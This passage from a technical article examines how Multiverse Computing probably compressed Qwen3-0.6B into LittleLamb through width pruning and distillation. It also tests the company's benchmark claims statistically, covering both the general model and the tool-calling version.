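Multiverse may still have used tensor networks. It could have used them to test which parts of the model tolerate compression, as Tomut and colleagues did in 2024, or it could have compressed the matrices into chains and then multiplied the chains out again. A multiplied-out matrix is as large as the one it replaces, so the second method could have changed the values in LittleLamb's matrices, but the reduction in size has to come from the narrower widths.

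The 2024 paper, as published, can't account for those widths. Its method left the embedding unchanged, while LittleLamb's lost 47% of its parameters.

Anyone with the weights could look for traces of a chain by rearranging a matrix as in the 2024 method and computing its singular values. A sharp drop after a certain number of values would suggest that the matrix had once been a chain. But retraining would blur the drop, so not finding one would be only weak evidence against a chain.

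### How to make a model narrower

Width pruning removes rows and columns from a model's matrices. Its most invasive form reduces the hidden width. Each layer adds its results to the token's list and passes the list on, so position 700 has to mean the same thing in every layer. To delete position 700, a developer must delete the matching row or column from the embedding and from all 196 matrices in the 28 layers.

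Two published methods could produce LittleLamb's shape. The simpler one ranks the positions and keeps the best. Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia made this approach popular in 2024 with Minitron, a family of pruned and distilled models. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, describe a version of it that the Qwen Team used on one of its own large models. Applied to Qwen3-0.6B, it would go like this:

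1. Run sample text through the model and record each token's list after the normalization steps.
2. For each of the 1,024 positions, average the size of the number there (ignoring its sign) over all tokens and layers. This is the position's importance score.
3. Keep the 544 positions with the highest scores and delete the other 480 from every matrix.
4. Score the 3,072 positions inside each feed-forward part in a similar way, and keep 2,560 of them. These positions belong to a single layer, so each layer can keep a different set.
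5. Retrain the smaller model to recover what it lost.

In *SlimQwen*'s notation, the score of position k is

I_k = (1/L) Σ_ℓ mean |RMSNorm(X_ℓ)_k|

where L is the number of layers, X_ℓ holds the token lists at layer ℓ, RMSNorm is the normalization step, and the mean runs over all tokens in the sample.

The weakness of this method is that different positions may hold overlapping information. Suppose two positions always hold nearly the same number, such as (5.0, 5.1) for one token and (−2.0, −1.9) for another. Both positions get high scores, although one is almost redundant. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) deals with this by rotating the lists before deleting anything. A 45-degree rotation turns the pairs into about (7.14, 0.07) and (−2.76, 0.07). All the variation is now in the first number, so the second can be deleted with almost no loss.

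SliceGPT does the same in 1,024 dimensions. It finds the directions along which the token lists vary most, rotates the lists so that these directions come first, and deletes the last positions. The rotation alone doesn't change the model's output if the matrices on either side absorb it, because the normalization step divides each list by its root mean square, which stays the same under rotation.

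SliceGPT would not work unchanged here because it computes a separate rotation for each layer and adds matrices to convert between them, and the Qwen3 format has no place for those matrices. Multiverse would have needed one rotation for the whole model, which fits each layer less well.

The shared embedding is the other problem. Before rotating, SliceGPT has to move the scale factors of each normalization step into the next matrix. After the last layer, that matrix is the embedding table, which is used again there to score possible next tokens. Changing the table there but not at the input would produce two different tables, and Felladrin confirms that LittleLamb still has only one. Retraining could repair the damage from merging the two tables again.

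Selecting positions by importance fits the released file more easily, but a rotation would be closer to the company's usual mathematics, because SVDs are a standard way to find the main directions. SliceGPT does not reduce the inner width of the feed-forward layers, so Multiverse would have needed a ranking step there even if it had used a rotation elsewhere. The method can't be determined from the file alone, and the company may have used a different one.

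### Retraining by distillation

Either route leaves a damaged model that needs healing. The usual way is to distill from the original. For each position in a text, the large model gives every vocabulary entry v a probability p_v and the small model gives it q_v. Training minimizes

KL = Σ_v p_v (log p_v − log q_v)

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the teacher splits its probability 80 to 20 between two words and the student splits it evenly, the value is 0.19. Training then raises the student's score for the first word and lowers it for the second, in proportion to the gap of 0.3.

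This requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. LittleLamb kept all 151,936 entries, so either Qwen3-0.6B or a larger Qwen3 model could have been its teacher.

Multiverse researchers Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied this step in detail in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*. They healed a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 3.23 billion parameters. They ran the teacher once, stored its 100 highest probabilities for each token, and trained the student on them. The training loss matched that of running both models together, while each step took 29% less time and peak memory fell from about 103 to 78 GB.

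The student's scores depended heavily on what it was trained to match. When Ryskulov and colleagues trained it to reproduce only the teacher's internal numbers, it scored about 28% on MMLU and 4% on GSM8K. When they used the teacher's output probabilities instead, it scored 59.9% and 65.9%. Combining the two gave 60.6% and 67.5%. The student started from the same compressed weights each time, so a careless choice of what to match can destroy most of a model's ability. In a post about the paper, Multiverse Computing (2026) says distillation determines most of a compressed model's final quality.

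Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a hidden width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336. The student has 28 layers and widths of 2,816 and 7,168, and it keeps all 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Counting ordinary matrices of these sizes, with separate input and output embeddings, gives 3.23 billion parameters. So this model has no tensor-network factors either, and Multiverse again reduced both widths without changing the number of heads. The paper cites only Minitron for how the team obtained the smaller model. This is only indirect evidence about LittleLamb, but it makes a Minitron-style method more plausible.

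### What happened when others pruned Qwen models

Experiments on other Qwen models suggest that healing restored much of LittleLamb's ability. Small models lose their harder skills very quickly when developers prune them. *COMPACT* (2025) compared several pruning methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the closest predecessor of LittleLamb's base model. When only 10% of the parameters were removed, GSM8K accuracy collapsed under every existing method, and MMLU accuracy fell nearly to chance under all but one.

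The paper's own method removes rare vocabulary entries as well as feed-forward positions. It did better, but at 35% pruning it scored only slightly above chance on both tests. Multiverse removed 51% of a model of about the same size without changing its vocabulary. Pruning alone would almost certainly have left that model useless for mathematics.

Larger models have more parameters to spare, though they show a similar pattern. In *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026) tested depth pruning, which removes whole layers. They used the Multiverse method that borrows from the physics of magnets. It estimates how removing each layer interacts with removing every other, then searches for the combination whose removal should do the least damage. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and there are 5.59 billion ways to remove 12 of them. Checking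 them all took about three and a half hours.

The best combination lowered Qwen3-14B's MMLU score only from 77.1 to 71.8, but the model's GSM8K score fell from 89.2 to zero. Judged by MMLU alone, the model would have seemed nearly intact. Jansen and colleagues then retrained it by distillation for about a day on four H200 chips.

LittleLamb still has all 28 layers, so Multiverse did not use depth pruning in the final model. Tests in *UniComp* support that choice. The version of Minitron that lost half its layers did substantially worse than the version that was made narrower, although both had the same distillation. The depth-pruned model kept 92% of the original's performance on knowledge but only 47% on reasoning. Removing layers does give a more predictable gain in speed, though.

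Although much depends on retraining, a small model can still do better if it starts from pruned weights rather than random values. Tang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-Next-80A3B, which has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. They built a much smaller model both ways and gave each version the same amount of training, including distillation from the original. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the pruned version scored 73.5 and the randomly initialized version 61.7, compared with 82.7 for the original.

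They also found that pruning in stages, with training in between, worked better than pruning all at once. Their model is more than a hundred times the size of Qwen3-0.6B and has a different design, so the benefit may differ in size for Qwen3-0.6B, though there would probably still be one. The study is good evidence that a compressed model can keep something useful from the original even after long retraining.

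### What Multiverse has disclosed

Multiverse Computing gives LittleLamb's base model, approximate compression rate and final size, and says it kept the original tokenizer. The training section of the company's model card covers only Qwen3-0.6B and points to Alibaba's report. The card describes the compression only as "proprietary". Its metadata lists a second parent besides Qwen3-0.6B, MultiverseComputing/LittleLamb-0.3B, without explaining what it is. It could be an intermediate version or an earlier name for the same model.

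The company does not say how it chose which parts to remove, whether it removed them in one step or several, which model, if any, served as the teacher, or what text it used for healing. It also gives no figure for the length or cost of the retraining.

Multiverse has been more open about Hypernova-60B, its half-size version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In *Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026), Ryskulov and colleagues say they healed it by distillation from the original model, on a mixture of two public collections, Nvidia's Nemotron data and SmolTalk 2. They describe the hardware, learning rate and number of training steps, but Multiverse keeps the compression method secret. The public version had further training that the paper doesn't cover.

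The same paper helps explain how the company can call a model like LittleLamb a product of CompactifAI. It refers to a "tensor-network compression operator", but the works it cites for this include the 2024 paper, the block-removal paper and an Nvidia method for searching for efficient model designs. It says in general terms that compression can mean removing attention heads, feed-forward neurons or whole layers, or "reducing embedding dimensionality", which means using a smaller hidden width. So by August 2026, the company was using tensor-network terms for a toolkit that also included ordinary pruning.

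Ryskulov and colleagues tested no Qwen models, and their paper came out more than three months after LittleLamb, so Multiverse may have healed LittleLamb on different data or in a different way. The missing data matters most for interpreting the benchmark scores, because without it outsiders can't tell how much of LittleLamb's ability survived from Qwen3-0.6B and how much came from new training.

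## The general model's scores in April 2026

Multiverse released LittleLamb with scores on three benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. It ran the same tests on the base model, Qwen3-0.6B, and on Google's Gemma 3 270M. Multiverse's headline result is that LittleLamb beats the base model on Humanity's Last Exam. The lead is probably about 10 questions out of 2,158 in thinking mode and 18 in non-thinking mode, so it could easily be chance. The clearest difference is on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, where LittleLamb gets about 850 fewer right than Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode.

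### The three benchmarks

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. Its questions offer up to ten answers each, so guessing gives about 10%.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four possible answers, and guessing gives 25%.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is much harder. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. Before human experts reviewed a question, the organizers tried it on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it.

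About 24% of the HLE questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest need a short exact answer, which a second language model grades. A model that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions would get at most a fifth of them right on average, or about 4.8% of the whole test.

Around 14% of the questions also include an image, which LittleLamb can't process. Multiverse used NeMo-Skills, a testing framework from the chip company NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's *Scientific knowledge* page says the framework's HLE question sets contain only text. NVIDIA's tutorial for the framework, *Reproducing Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B-V1.5 Evals* (2025), gives the test's length as 2,158 questions. *ReThinker* (2026) gives the same number for the text-only version and puts the multiple-choice share at 24%.

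### The scores

These are the percentages of correct answers in Multiverse Computing's model card, with the guessing level added. Gemma 3 270M has no thinking mode, so it has one score per test.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Gemma 3 270M | Qwen3-0.6B, thinking | LittleLamb, thinking | Qwen3-0.6B, non-thinking | LittleLamb, non-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | about 10 | 6.23 | 38.27 | 31.21 | 25.72 | 25.11 |
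| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 21.21 | 29.59 | 28.18 | 27.77 | 24.04 |
| HLE | up to 4.8 | 4.00 | 5.65 | 6.12 | 4.54 | 5.37 |

Multiverse ran both Qwen-based models with the settings that Alibaba recommends for Qwen3-0.6B. With these settings, the software picks each token at random from the more likely candidates instead of always taking the most likely one, so a second run would produce different answers and slightly different scores. Multiverse set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to 0.6 for thinking mode and 0.7 for non-thinking mode. The card doesn't give the number of runs, the model that judged the HLE answers, or the settings for Gemma.

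### The lead on Humanity's Last Exam

If each model answered the 2,158 text questions once in each mode, LittleLamb got 132 right in thinking mode and Qwen3-0.6B got 122. In non-thinking mode, LittleLamb got about 116 right and Qwen3-0.6B got about 98.

The standard error of a difference indicates how much it would typically vary through luck alone. For two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, on n questions each, it is

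SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

This gives a standard error of 0.72 percentage points for thinking mode and 0.66 for non-thinking mode. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. LittleLamb's lead of 0.47 points in thinking mode is 0.7 standard errors, and its lead of 0.83 in non-thinking mode is 1.3. Two equally good models would differ by at least these amounts about 51% and 21% of the time, respectively. Using all 2,500 questions lowers the standard errors only to 0.67 and 0.61. The average of the two leads is also only about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

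It seems likely, but isn't certain, that each HLE score in the table comes from a single run. Three of the five scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 2,158 questions. LittleLamb's 5.37 matches only if Multiverse rounded it down, and Gemma's 4.00 doesn't match at all. If Multiverse averaged five runs, the standard errors could fall to roughly 0.3 points. The non-thinking lead would then be statistically significant, but the thinking lead still would not be.

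(Another NVIDIA page, NVIDIA's *NeMo Skills Integration*, lists HLE at about 500 questions. Neither of LittleLamb's scores could come from a single run of 500, because each question would then be worth 0.2 points.)

Multiverse could get a sharper answer from a paired test, since both models answered the same questions. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which model is better. What matters is b, the number that only LittleLamb got right, and c, the number that only Qwen3-0.6B got right. The lead, measured in standard errors, is approximately

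z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With the counts above, b − c is 10 in thinking mode and 18 in non-thinking mode. The more correct answers the two models share, the smaller b + c is and the larger z is for the same lead. In non-thinking mode, z would just reach the usual threshold of 1.96 if the models shared 65 correct answers, which would make b 51 and c 33. In thinking mode, they would have to share 114 of Qwen3-0.6B's 122 correct answers to reach it, which is hard to believe if many of those answers were lucky guesses.

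The card gives only totals, so outsiders can't run this test without repeating the benchmark. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) reports its results better. It compares pruned models question by question, repeats most of its main comparisons with three training runs, and publishes every answer.

### What a score of 6% means

Even a statistically solid lead would be weak evidence of ability, because all the scores are so close to what random guessing would produce. The text-only test has roughly 520 multiple-choice questions. Picking options at random would get up to 104 of them right, compared with LittleLamb's 132 and 116. Some of the other questions ask for a small whole number, which a model can also guess. LittleLamb might lead only because it gives an answer more often.

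A higher HLE score does not necessarily mean that a model knows more. In the same framework, with reasoning switched off, NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model scored 3.92% on HLE, below LittleLamb's 5.37%. In the same mode, it scored 69.19% on MMLU-Pro, compared with LittleLamb's 25.11%. NVIDIA's results list "no answer" for 59% of the larger model's HLE attempts, which probably explains much of its low score.

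NVIDIA also found that changing the judge could move the Nemotron model's HLE score by 0.8 to 1 point, more than the gap between LittleLamb and Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode. Multiverse presumably used one judge for all its models, in which case most of this effect would cancel out.

Phan and colleagues, who made the test, caution that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Scale AI, the data company that created HLE with the Center for AI Safety, gives margins of about ±0.9 points for scores near 5% on its leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Models there share a rank when their margins overlap, and seven models scoring between 6.58 and 8.61 are tied for fourth place. By that rule, LittleLamb and Qwen3-0.6B would be tied in both modes.

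The other half of the headline claim, that LittleLamb beats Gemma 3 270M on HLE, is better supported. LittleLamb leads by 2.12 points in thinking mode, or about three standard errors. In its press release, Multiverse Computing claims the same two wins for the tool-calling model, but that model's card has no HLE score.

### GPQA Diamond is too hard and too short

The GPQA Diamond scores in the table run from 21 to 30, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they do not settle the comparison either.

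These scores look like averages of five runs. LittleLamb's 28.18% doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 198 questions, but it does match 279 out of 990, the total number of questions over five runs. The other four scores also fit if Multiverse rounded two of them down. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as the card doesn't mention repeated runs.

Over five runs, random guessing would usually average between 22% and 28%. Both Qwen-based models score slightly above that range in thinking mode, so their scores may reflect a little knowledge of the material. LittleLamb's score without thinking, 24.04%, is no better than guessing.

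LittleLamb scores 1.4 points below its base model in thinking mode and 3.7 points below in non-thinking mode. The standard error of these differences is at least about 2 points, and it could be more than 4 because the test has only 198 questions and repeated runs reuse them. The losses may be real, but they are too small relative to this error to be sure.

Much larger models have the same difficulty. In *UniComp*'s tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.33% on GPQA Diamond, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.1% to 40.2%. After pruning with Wanda, it scored 23.30%. Although that is 70% of the original score, it is no better than guessing.

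### The clear loss is in thinking mode

MMLU-Pro is the most informative of the three tests because it has the most questions and both Qwen-based models score well above chance. In thinking mode, the score falls from 38.27 with Qwen3-0.6B to 31.21 with LittleLamb. This drop of 7.06 points is 18% of the base model's score and more than 11 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. In non-thinking mode, the score falls only from 25.72 to 25.11, a difference of about one standard error.

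Thinking adds 12.6 points to Qwen3-0.6B's score but only 6.1 to LittleLamb's. Compression roughly halved the gain from thinking and barely lowered the score without it.

The tool-calling model shows a similar pattern. Multiverse Computing reports 28.74 for it on MMLU-Pro in thinking mode and 23.71 in non-thinking mode. This makes a faulty test run a less likely explanation, though the evidence isn't fully independent because both models have the same compressed base.

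One objection is that Qwen3-0.6B has less to lose in non-thinking mode, where it starts closer to chance. Dhoka and colleagues use a correction for this. It measures how much of the original model's advantage over guessing remains:

retention = (compressed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Random guessing would score 10%. Measured above that level, LittleLamb retains 75% of the base model's score in thinking mode and 96% in non-thinking mode. The gap between the modes remains, and the loss in thinking mode looks somewhat worse, at 25% rather than the 18% calculated from raw scores.

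### What compression usually damages

Several studies from 2026 help explain the pattern, although none tested LittleLamb. *UniComp* covered seven compression techniques and more than 40 datasets, and found that pruning hurts reasoning more than knowledge. One of its smaller experiments measured the accuracy of LittleLamb's base model on the GSM8K math problems after compression. Two pruning methods that each removed half of the parameters, without retraining, reduced accuracy far more than two methods that stored the parameters in 4 bits.

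| Model | Original | Half pruned (two methods) | 4-bit (two methods) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.28 | 4.78 and 2.73 | 34.19 and 30.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.04 | 12.13 and 17.89 | 49.73 and 67.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.31 | 79.00 and 78.39 | 86.73 and 87.49 |

Pruning cut the smallest model's math score by about 90% and the 14-billion-parameter model's by about 12%. LittleLamb's loss on MMLU-Pro is far smaller, which is consistent with healing having repaired much of the damage. The comparison is rough because the pruning methods set individual parameters to zero instead of making the model narrower, and Multiverse published no GSM8K score for LittleLamb.

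Dhoka and colleagues removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, and measured the damage to six abilities and their recovery. Mathematics fell to between 0 and 7% of its original level in every model, and function calling to between 0 and 5%.

Knowledge seemed to hold up better, partly because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. The pruned Llama-3.2-1B kept 76% of the original's MMLU score but did no better than guessing. Comparisons of percentages "retained" can therefore mislead, including LittleLamb's on GPQA Diamond.

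They then healed the models. Mathematical ability returned slowly, and the amount of training mattered more than planning the data mix. They compared a planned mix of 1 million tokens, which had taken another 3.48 million to plan, with an even mix of 4.48 million. The longer training recovered mathematics significantly better in three of the four models, or in one of the four under a stricter test that also allowed for random variation between training runs. Longer healing, or healing with more worked reasoning, might therefore have recovered more of LittleLamb's thinking-mode score, but this is a guess because Multiverse hasn't published its healing data or budget.

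The text used to choose what to prune also affects the pruned model's scores. *UniComp* pruned Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, one of its two pruning methods. Switching from ordinary web text to math and science problems raised the pruned model's GSM8K score from 36.92 to 55.04. Scores on knowledge tests changed little or improved.

Not every study finds that compression harms reasoning most. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve public models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, once by pruning 30% of the weights and once by 4-bit quantization, and measured the effect on mathematics, code and question answering. The ability that declined most depended on the model family, and the size of the decline varied a hundredfold.

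Their measure may partly explain the disagreement. They supplied a correct answer and checked how much probability a model gave it, using 64 examples per ability. This doesn't capture how a model that writes its own reasoning has to build on its earlier mistakes. The tests that let models write out their solutions are probably a better guide to LittleLamb's thinking mode.

### Two explanations for the lost reasoning

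If compression makes each reasoning step slightly less reliable, the errors may add up and affect a long chain of steps much more than a short reply. A model can still reason within its reply in non-thinking mode, but much less. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron model averaged 625 tokens per MMLU-Pro question with reasoning off and 4,879 with it on.

Compressed models may also fail to finish their reasoning. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) finds that pruning adds redundant steps to solutions that still succeed and produces more incomplete reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) cites earlier work in which pruned models reasoned longer and less accurately. If LittleLamb sometimes reaches the token limit before giving an answer, it would lose points on questions it could otherwise have answered.

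Multiverse could probably separate these two explanations with data it already has. NeMo-Skills reports the average number of tokens and, for multiple-choice tests, the share of questions without an answer, but the card includes neither figure. A high share of missing answers would suggest unfinished reasoning, and developers could then try a higher token limit or additional training on shorter solutions. If LittleLamb finishes as often as Qwen3-0.6B but is wrong more often, the problem is harder to fix.

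### How the scores compare with the company's claims

The MMLU-Pro result contradicts Lizaso's statement in the press release that compression need not sacrifice capability. It also contradicts Multiverse Computing's launch post, which says CompactifAI shrinks the model "while preserving the reasoning behavior" of Qwen3. LittleLamb's thinking mode still helps, but only about half as much as before compression. The launch post does not mention the MMLU-Pro, GPQA or HLE scores and refers readers to Hugging Face for the full benchmarks.

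The company's advertised loss of 2 to 3% fits only the mode without thinking. On MMLU-Pro, LittleLamb loses 2.4% of the base model's score in that mode and 18% with thinking.

Multiverse removed half the parameters from an already very small network, and LittleLamb kept 98% of the base model's MMLU-Pro score in non-thinking mode and 82% in thinking mode. This is still a respectable result, considering how badly Qwen3-0.6B did in *UniComp*'s pruning tests. Judging by these scores, LittleLamb loses very little performance in applications that only need quick answers.

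It also scores far higher than Gemma 3 270M on MMLU-Pro, with 25.11 or 31.21 against 6.23. The gap probably overstates the difference in knowledge, because Gemma's score is below the 10% expected from guessing. Most likely, many of Gemma's answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. A model that guessed at random and gave a readable answer 62% of the time would get about the same score.

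FunctionGemma, Google's function-calling version of Gemma, supports this reading. The tool-calling model's card lists FunctionGemma at 0.42% on MMLU-Pro and 2.53% on GPQA Diamond, far below what guessing would score. Following format instructions is a useful skill, so LittleLamb deserves some credit for it, but the scores can't show how much more it knows than Gemma. LittleLamb also has roughly twice as many parameters in its layers as Gemma.

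A more useful comparison would be with Qwen3-0.6B stored in 4 bits, which developers can make with free tools. With its layers in 4 bits and its embedding in 16, that model would take about 0.53 GB, slightly less than LittleLamb at 16 bits. In *UniComp*'s test, the 4-bit version kept 73 to 83% of the original's math score. Multiverse did not report this comparison, and LittleLamb might do better or worse on the same test.

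### No scores in Spanish

Multiverse lists English and Spanish as LittleLamb's supported languages, but the card has no Spanish test result. HLE's organizers required questions in clear English, and the standard versions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are also in English. Good scores in English don't guarantee good scores in Spanish. When *UniComp* pruned half of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, its score on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 62.00 to 49.00 in Spanish, a loss of 21%, and from 69.75 to 58.75 in English, a loss of 16%. With SparseGPT, the losses in the two languages were almost the same, at about 12%. As an easy first check, Multiverse could run a Spanish version of MMLU on both LittleLamb and Qwen3-0.6B.

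## The tool-calling and mobile models

Multiverse trained the tool-calling model further on function calls and advertises a 74% improvement over Qwen3-0.6B on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of that skill. The figure compares the two models in non-thinking mode, where Qwen3-0.6B rarely produced a call that the test could read. In thinking mode, Qwen3-0.6B scores slightly higher overall than the tool-calling model. The tool-calling model's advantage is that it scores almost as high overall without thinking as with it, so an app can skip the slow reasoning step. Multiverse also claims that the mobile model beats Google's FunctionGemma at phone commands, but its announcements give no scores for this.

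### One function call from start to finish

A developer first describes each function that the model may use, normally in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. For the Paris weather question, the description might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Gets the forecast for a city on a given date.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
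      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

The call then goes through five steps:

1. Software joins the description and the user's question into one text, with markers between the parts. The model learns about `get_weather` from this text, so it can use functions that it never saw in training.
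2. The model reasons first if thinking mode is on. It then opens a marked block and writes the function name with the arguments "Paris" and "2026-02-10", having converted the date to the format in the description.
3. A program called a parser looks for the marked block and reads the JSON inside. If the model leaves out a marker or a bracket, the parser may find no call at all, even if the function and the city are right.
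4. The developer's own program checks the arguments and queries the weather service.
5. The program adds the forecast to the text and runs the model a second time to get the reply.

The model can choose the wrong function, fill in a wrong argument, call a function when none fits, or reply with text when it should have made a call. A parsing failure in step 3 can look the same as the model making no call, which matters for the scores below.

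### What the extra training adds

Qwen3-0.6B could already write function calls, and LittleLamb uses the same call format. Multiverse Computing doesn't say where the examples for the extra fine-tuning came from, how many there were, or how long the training took.

In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) show how developers can build such data. They wanted to teach Google's model 15 phone functions, such as sending a text message or changing the screen brightness. They had a stronger model use the function descriptions to write about 300 user requests for each function, plus about 5,000 requests that needed more than one, all with the correct calls. A program then checked that every function existed and that every required argument was present and of the right type. Bad examples were repaired or dropped, which left about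 9,500 conversations.

During training, only mistakes in the model's answer counted, because the function descriptions take up most of the text and the model doesn't need to learn to write them. Accuracy on new examples rose from 29.3% to 76.5%, but these examples came from the same process as the training data, which makes a large gain easier to achieve. If Multiverse trained LittleLamb on questions that resemble BFCL's, a large gain on BFCL would be easier to achieve too, but outsiders can't check this without the training data.

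Two missing BFCL scores would help separate the effect of compression from the effect of fine-tuning. They are the compressed model's score before its function-call training and the full-size Qwen3-0.6B's score after the same training. The full-size model would probably improve too. *STAR* (2026), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, raised Qwen3-0.6B from 47.33 to 51.70 on version 3 of BFCL and from 27.20 to 53.00 on ACEBench, another function-calling test.

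### FunctionGemma, the main rival

Google built FunctionGemma from Gemma 3 270M after developers asked for function calling more than any other feature. Google's announcement, *FunctionGemma*, recommends the model for apps with a fixed set of actions, such as smart-home or media controls. It can also handle common commands on the device and pass harder requests to a larger model.

Google expects developers to fine-tune FunctionGemma before they use it. The model is not meant for direct conversation, according to its model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *functiongemma-270m-it*. Google also gives little detail about the training data, though slightly more than Multiverse does. It names two kinds, public function descriptions and examples of conversations that use functions.

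The two models also format tool calls differently. FunctionGemma puts the word "call", the function name and the arguments between its own markers, in a shorter notation than JSON. A test therefore needs a separate parser for each model.

### How the two benchmarks work

BFCL checks most calls without running them. As *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* explains, a program breaks each call into its parts (an abstract syntax tree), which lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions. It can then compare the function name and arguments with the accepted answers. The questions that need only one reply fall into six types:

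- **Simple:** one function is available and the model has to call it once.
- **Multiple:** several functions are available and the model has to pick one.
- **Parallel:** the model has to call a function several times, for example to get the weather in three cities.
- **Parallel multiple:** the model has to make several calls and also choose between functions.
- **Relevance:** a suitable function is available, and the model passes if it calls something.
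- **Irrelevance:** no available function fits, and the model passes if it makes no call.

The first four types come in two sets. The benchmark's makers wrote one, and users contributed the other, called "live".

Version 4, which Multiverse used, also has longer tasks. In the multi-turn part, a conversation requires several calls, sometimes with a function or a detail missing. The agentic part tests web search and memory. Multiverse ran the benchmark with EvalScope, a testing program whose manual, EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, gives this formula for the total:

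total = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

Hallucination here means the irrelevance questions. The relevance questions don't count toward the total.

τ²-Bench (pronounced "tau squared") tests whole customer-service conversations. The model plays an agent for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another language model plays the customer. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added the phone-company tasks, in which the customer can use tools too. The agent then has to guide someone through a repair instead of doing everything itself, and the models they tested did much worse under those conditions. For the airline and shop tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes two requirements for success: the agent must tell the customer all the essential information, and the company's database must end up in the right state.

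### The published scores

These results come from Multiverse Computing's card for the tool-calling model, which is labeled "LittleLamb" in the table. All scores are percentages. The card does not include question counts.

| Test | Questions | FunctionGemma | Qwen3-0.6B, thinking | LittleLamb, thinking | Qwen3-0.6B, non-thinking | LittleLamb, non-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
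| Simple | 550 | 61.60 | 72.73 | 72.36 | 12.73 | 70.55 |
| Multiple | 200 | 63.50 | 85.00 | 89.50 | 20.00 | 80.50 |
| Parallel | 200 | 39.00 | 70.00 | 70.00 | 18.00 | 71.50 |
| Parallel multiple | 200 | 29.50 | 71.50 | 68.00 | 30.50 | 70.50 |
| Live simple | 258 | 36.20 | 63.18 | 64.34 | 4.65 | 62.02 |
| Live multiple | 1,053 | 25.70 | 56.41 | 60.78 | 11.02 | 50.43 |
| Live parallel | 16 | 22.90 | 50.00 | 62.50 | 0.00 | 43.75 |
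| Live parallel multiple | 24 | 20.80 | 50.00 | 45.83 | 12.50 | 29.17 |
| Relevance | 16 | 61.10 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 12.50 | 75.00 |
| Irrelevance | 240 | 73.70 | 84.58 | 77.92 | 97.50 | 87.50 |
| BFCL v4 total | – | 27.03 | 54.08 | 51.55 | 29.17 | 50.51 |
| τ²-Bench | – | 5.05 | 19.59 | 18.70 | 15.50 | 26.67 |

The counts of 258, 16 and 24 live questions come from HuanzhiMao, in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, a post on the project's discussion board. The other counts are inferred from the scores, which match whole numbers of correct answers at these sizes. The ten rows add up to 2,757 questions. The model card *Thimble* gives a total of 3,641 single-turn questions in BFCL v4, so 884 are missing from Multiverse's card. They are probably the live irrelevance questions, of which HuanzhiMao counted 875 in an earlier version.

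Score differences in the smallest categories mean very little. LittleLamb's 12.5-point lead on live parallel calls in thinking mode comes from 10 correct answers against 8, and its 4-point deficit on live parallel multiple calls comes from 11 against 12.

The eight categories that require specific calls contain 2,501 questions in total. LittleLamb gets 1,680 right with thinking (67%) and 1,538 without (61%). Qwen3-0.6B gets 1,630 right with thinking (65%) and only 338 without (14%). Multiverse removed half of the original model's parameters, yet with thinking, the fine-tuned model writes correct calls at least as often as the original. This is a much better result than the general model's loss of reasoning on MMLU-Pro would suggest.

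LittleLamb also beats FunctionGemma in all ten categories, in both modes. The biggest gaps are on requests that need several calls. Multiverse took FunctionGemma's scores from Google rather than running the tests itself, and the two companies may have used different versions of BFCL. FunctionGemma's relevance score of 61.1% fits 11 correct answers out of 18, while LittleLamb's scores fit a set of 16. A difference in versions can't explain gaps of 30 to 40 points. But Google designed FunctionGemma to be fine-tuned, so a comparison after fine-tuning would be more useful to developers who plan to do so.

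### Where the 74% comes from

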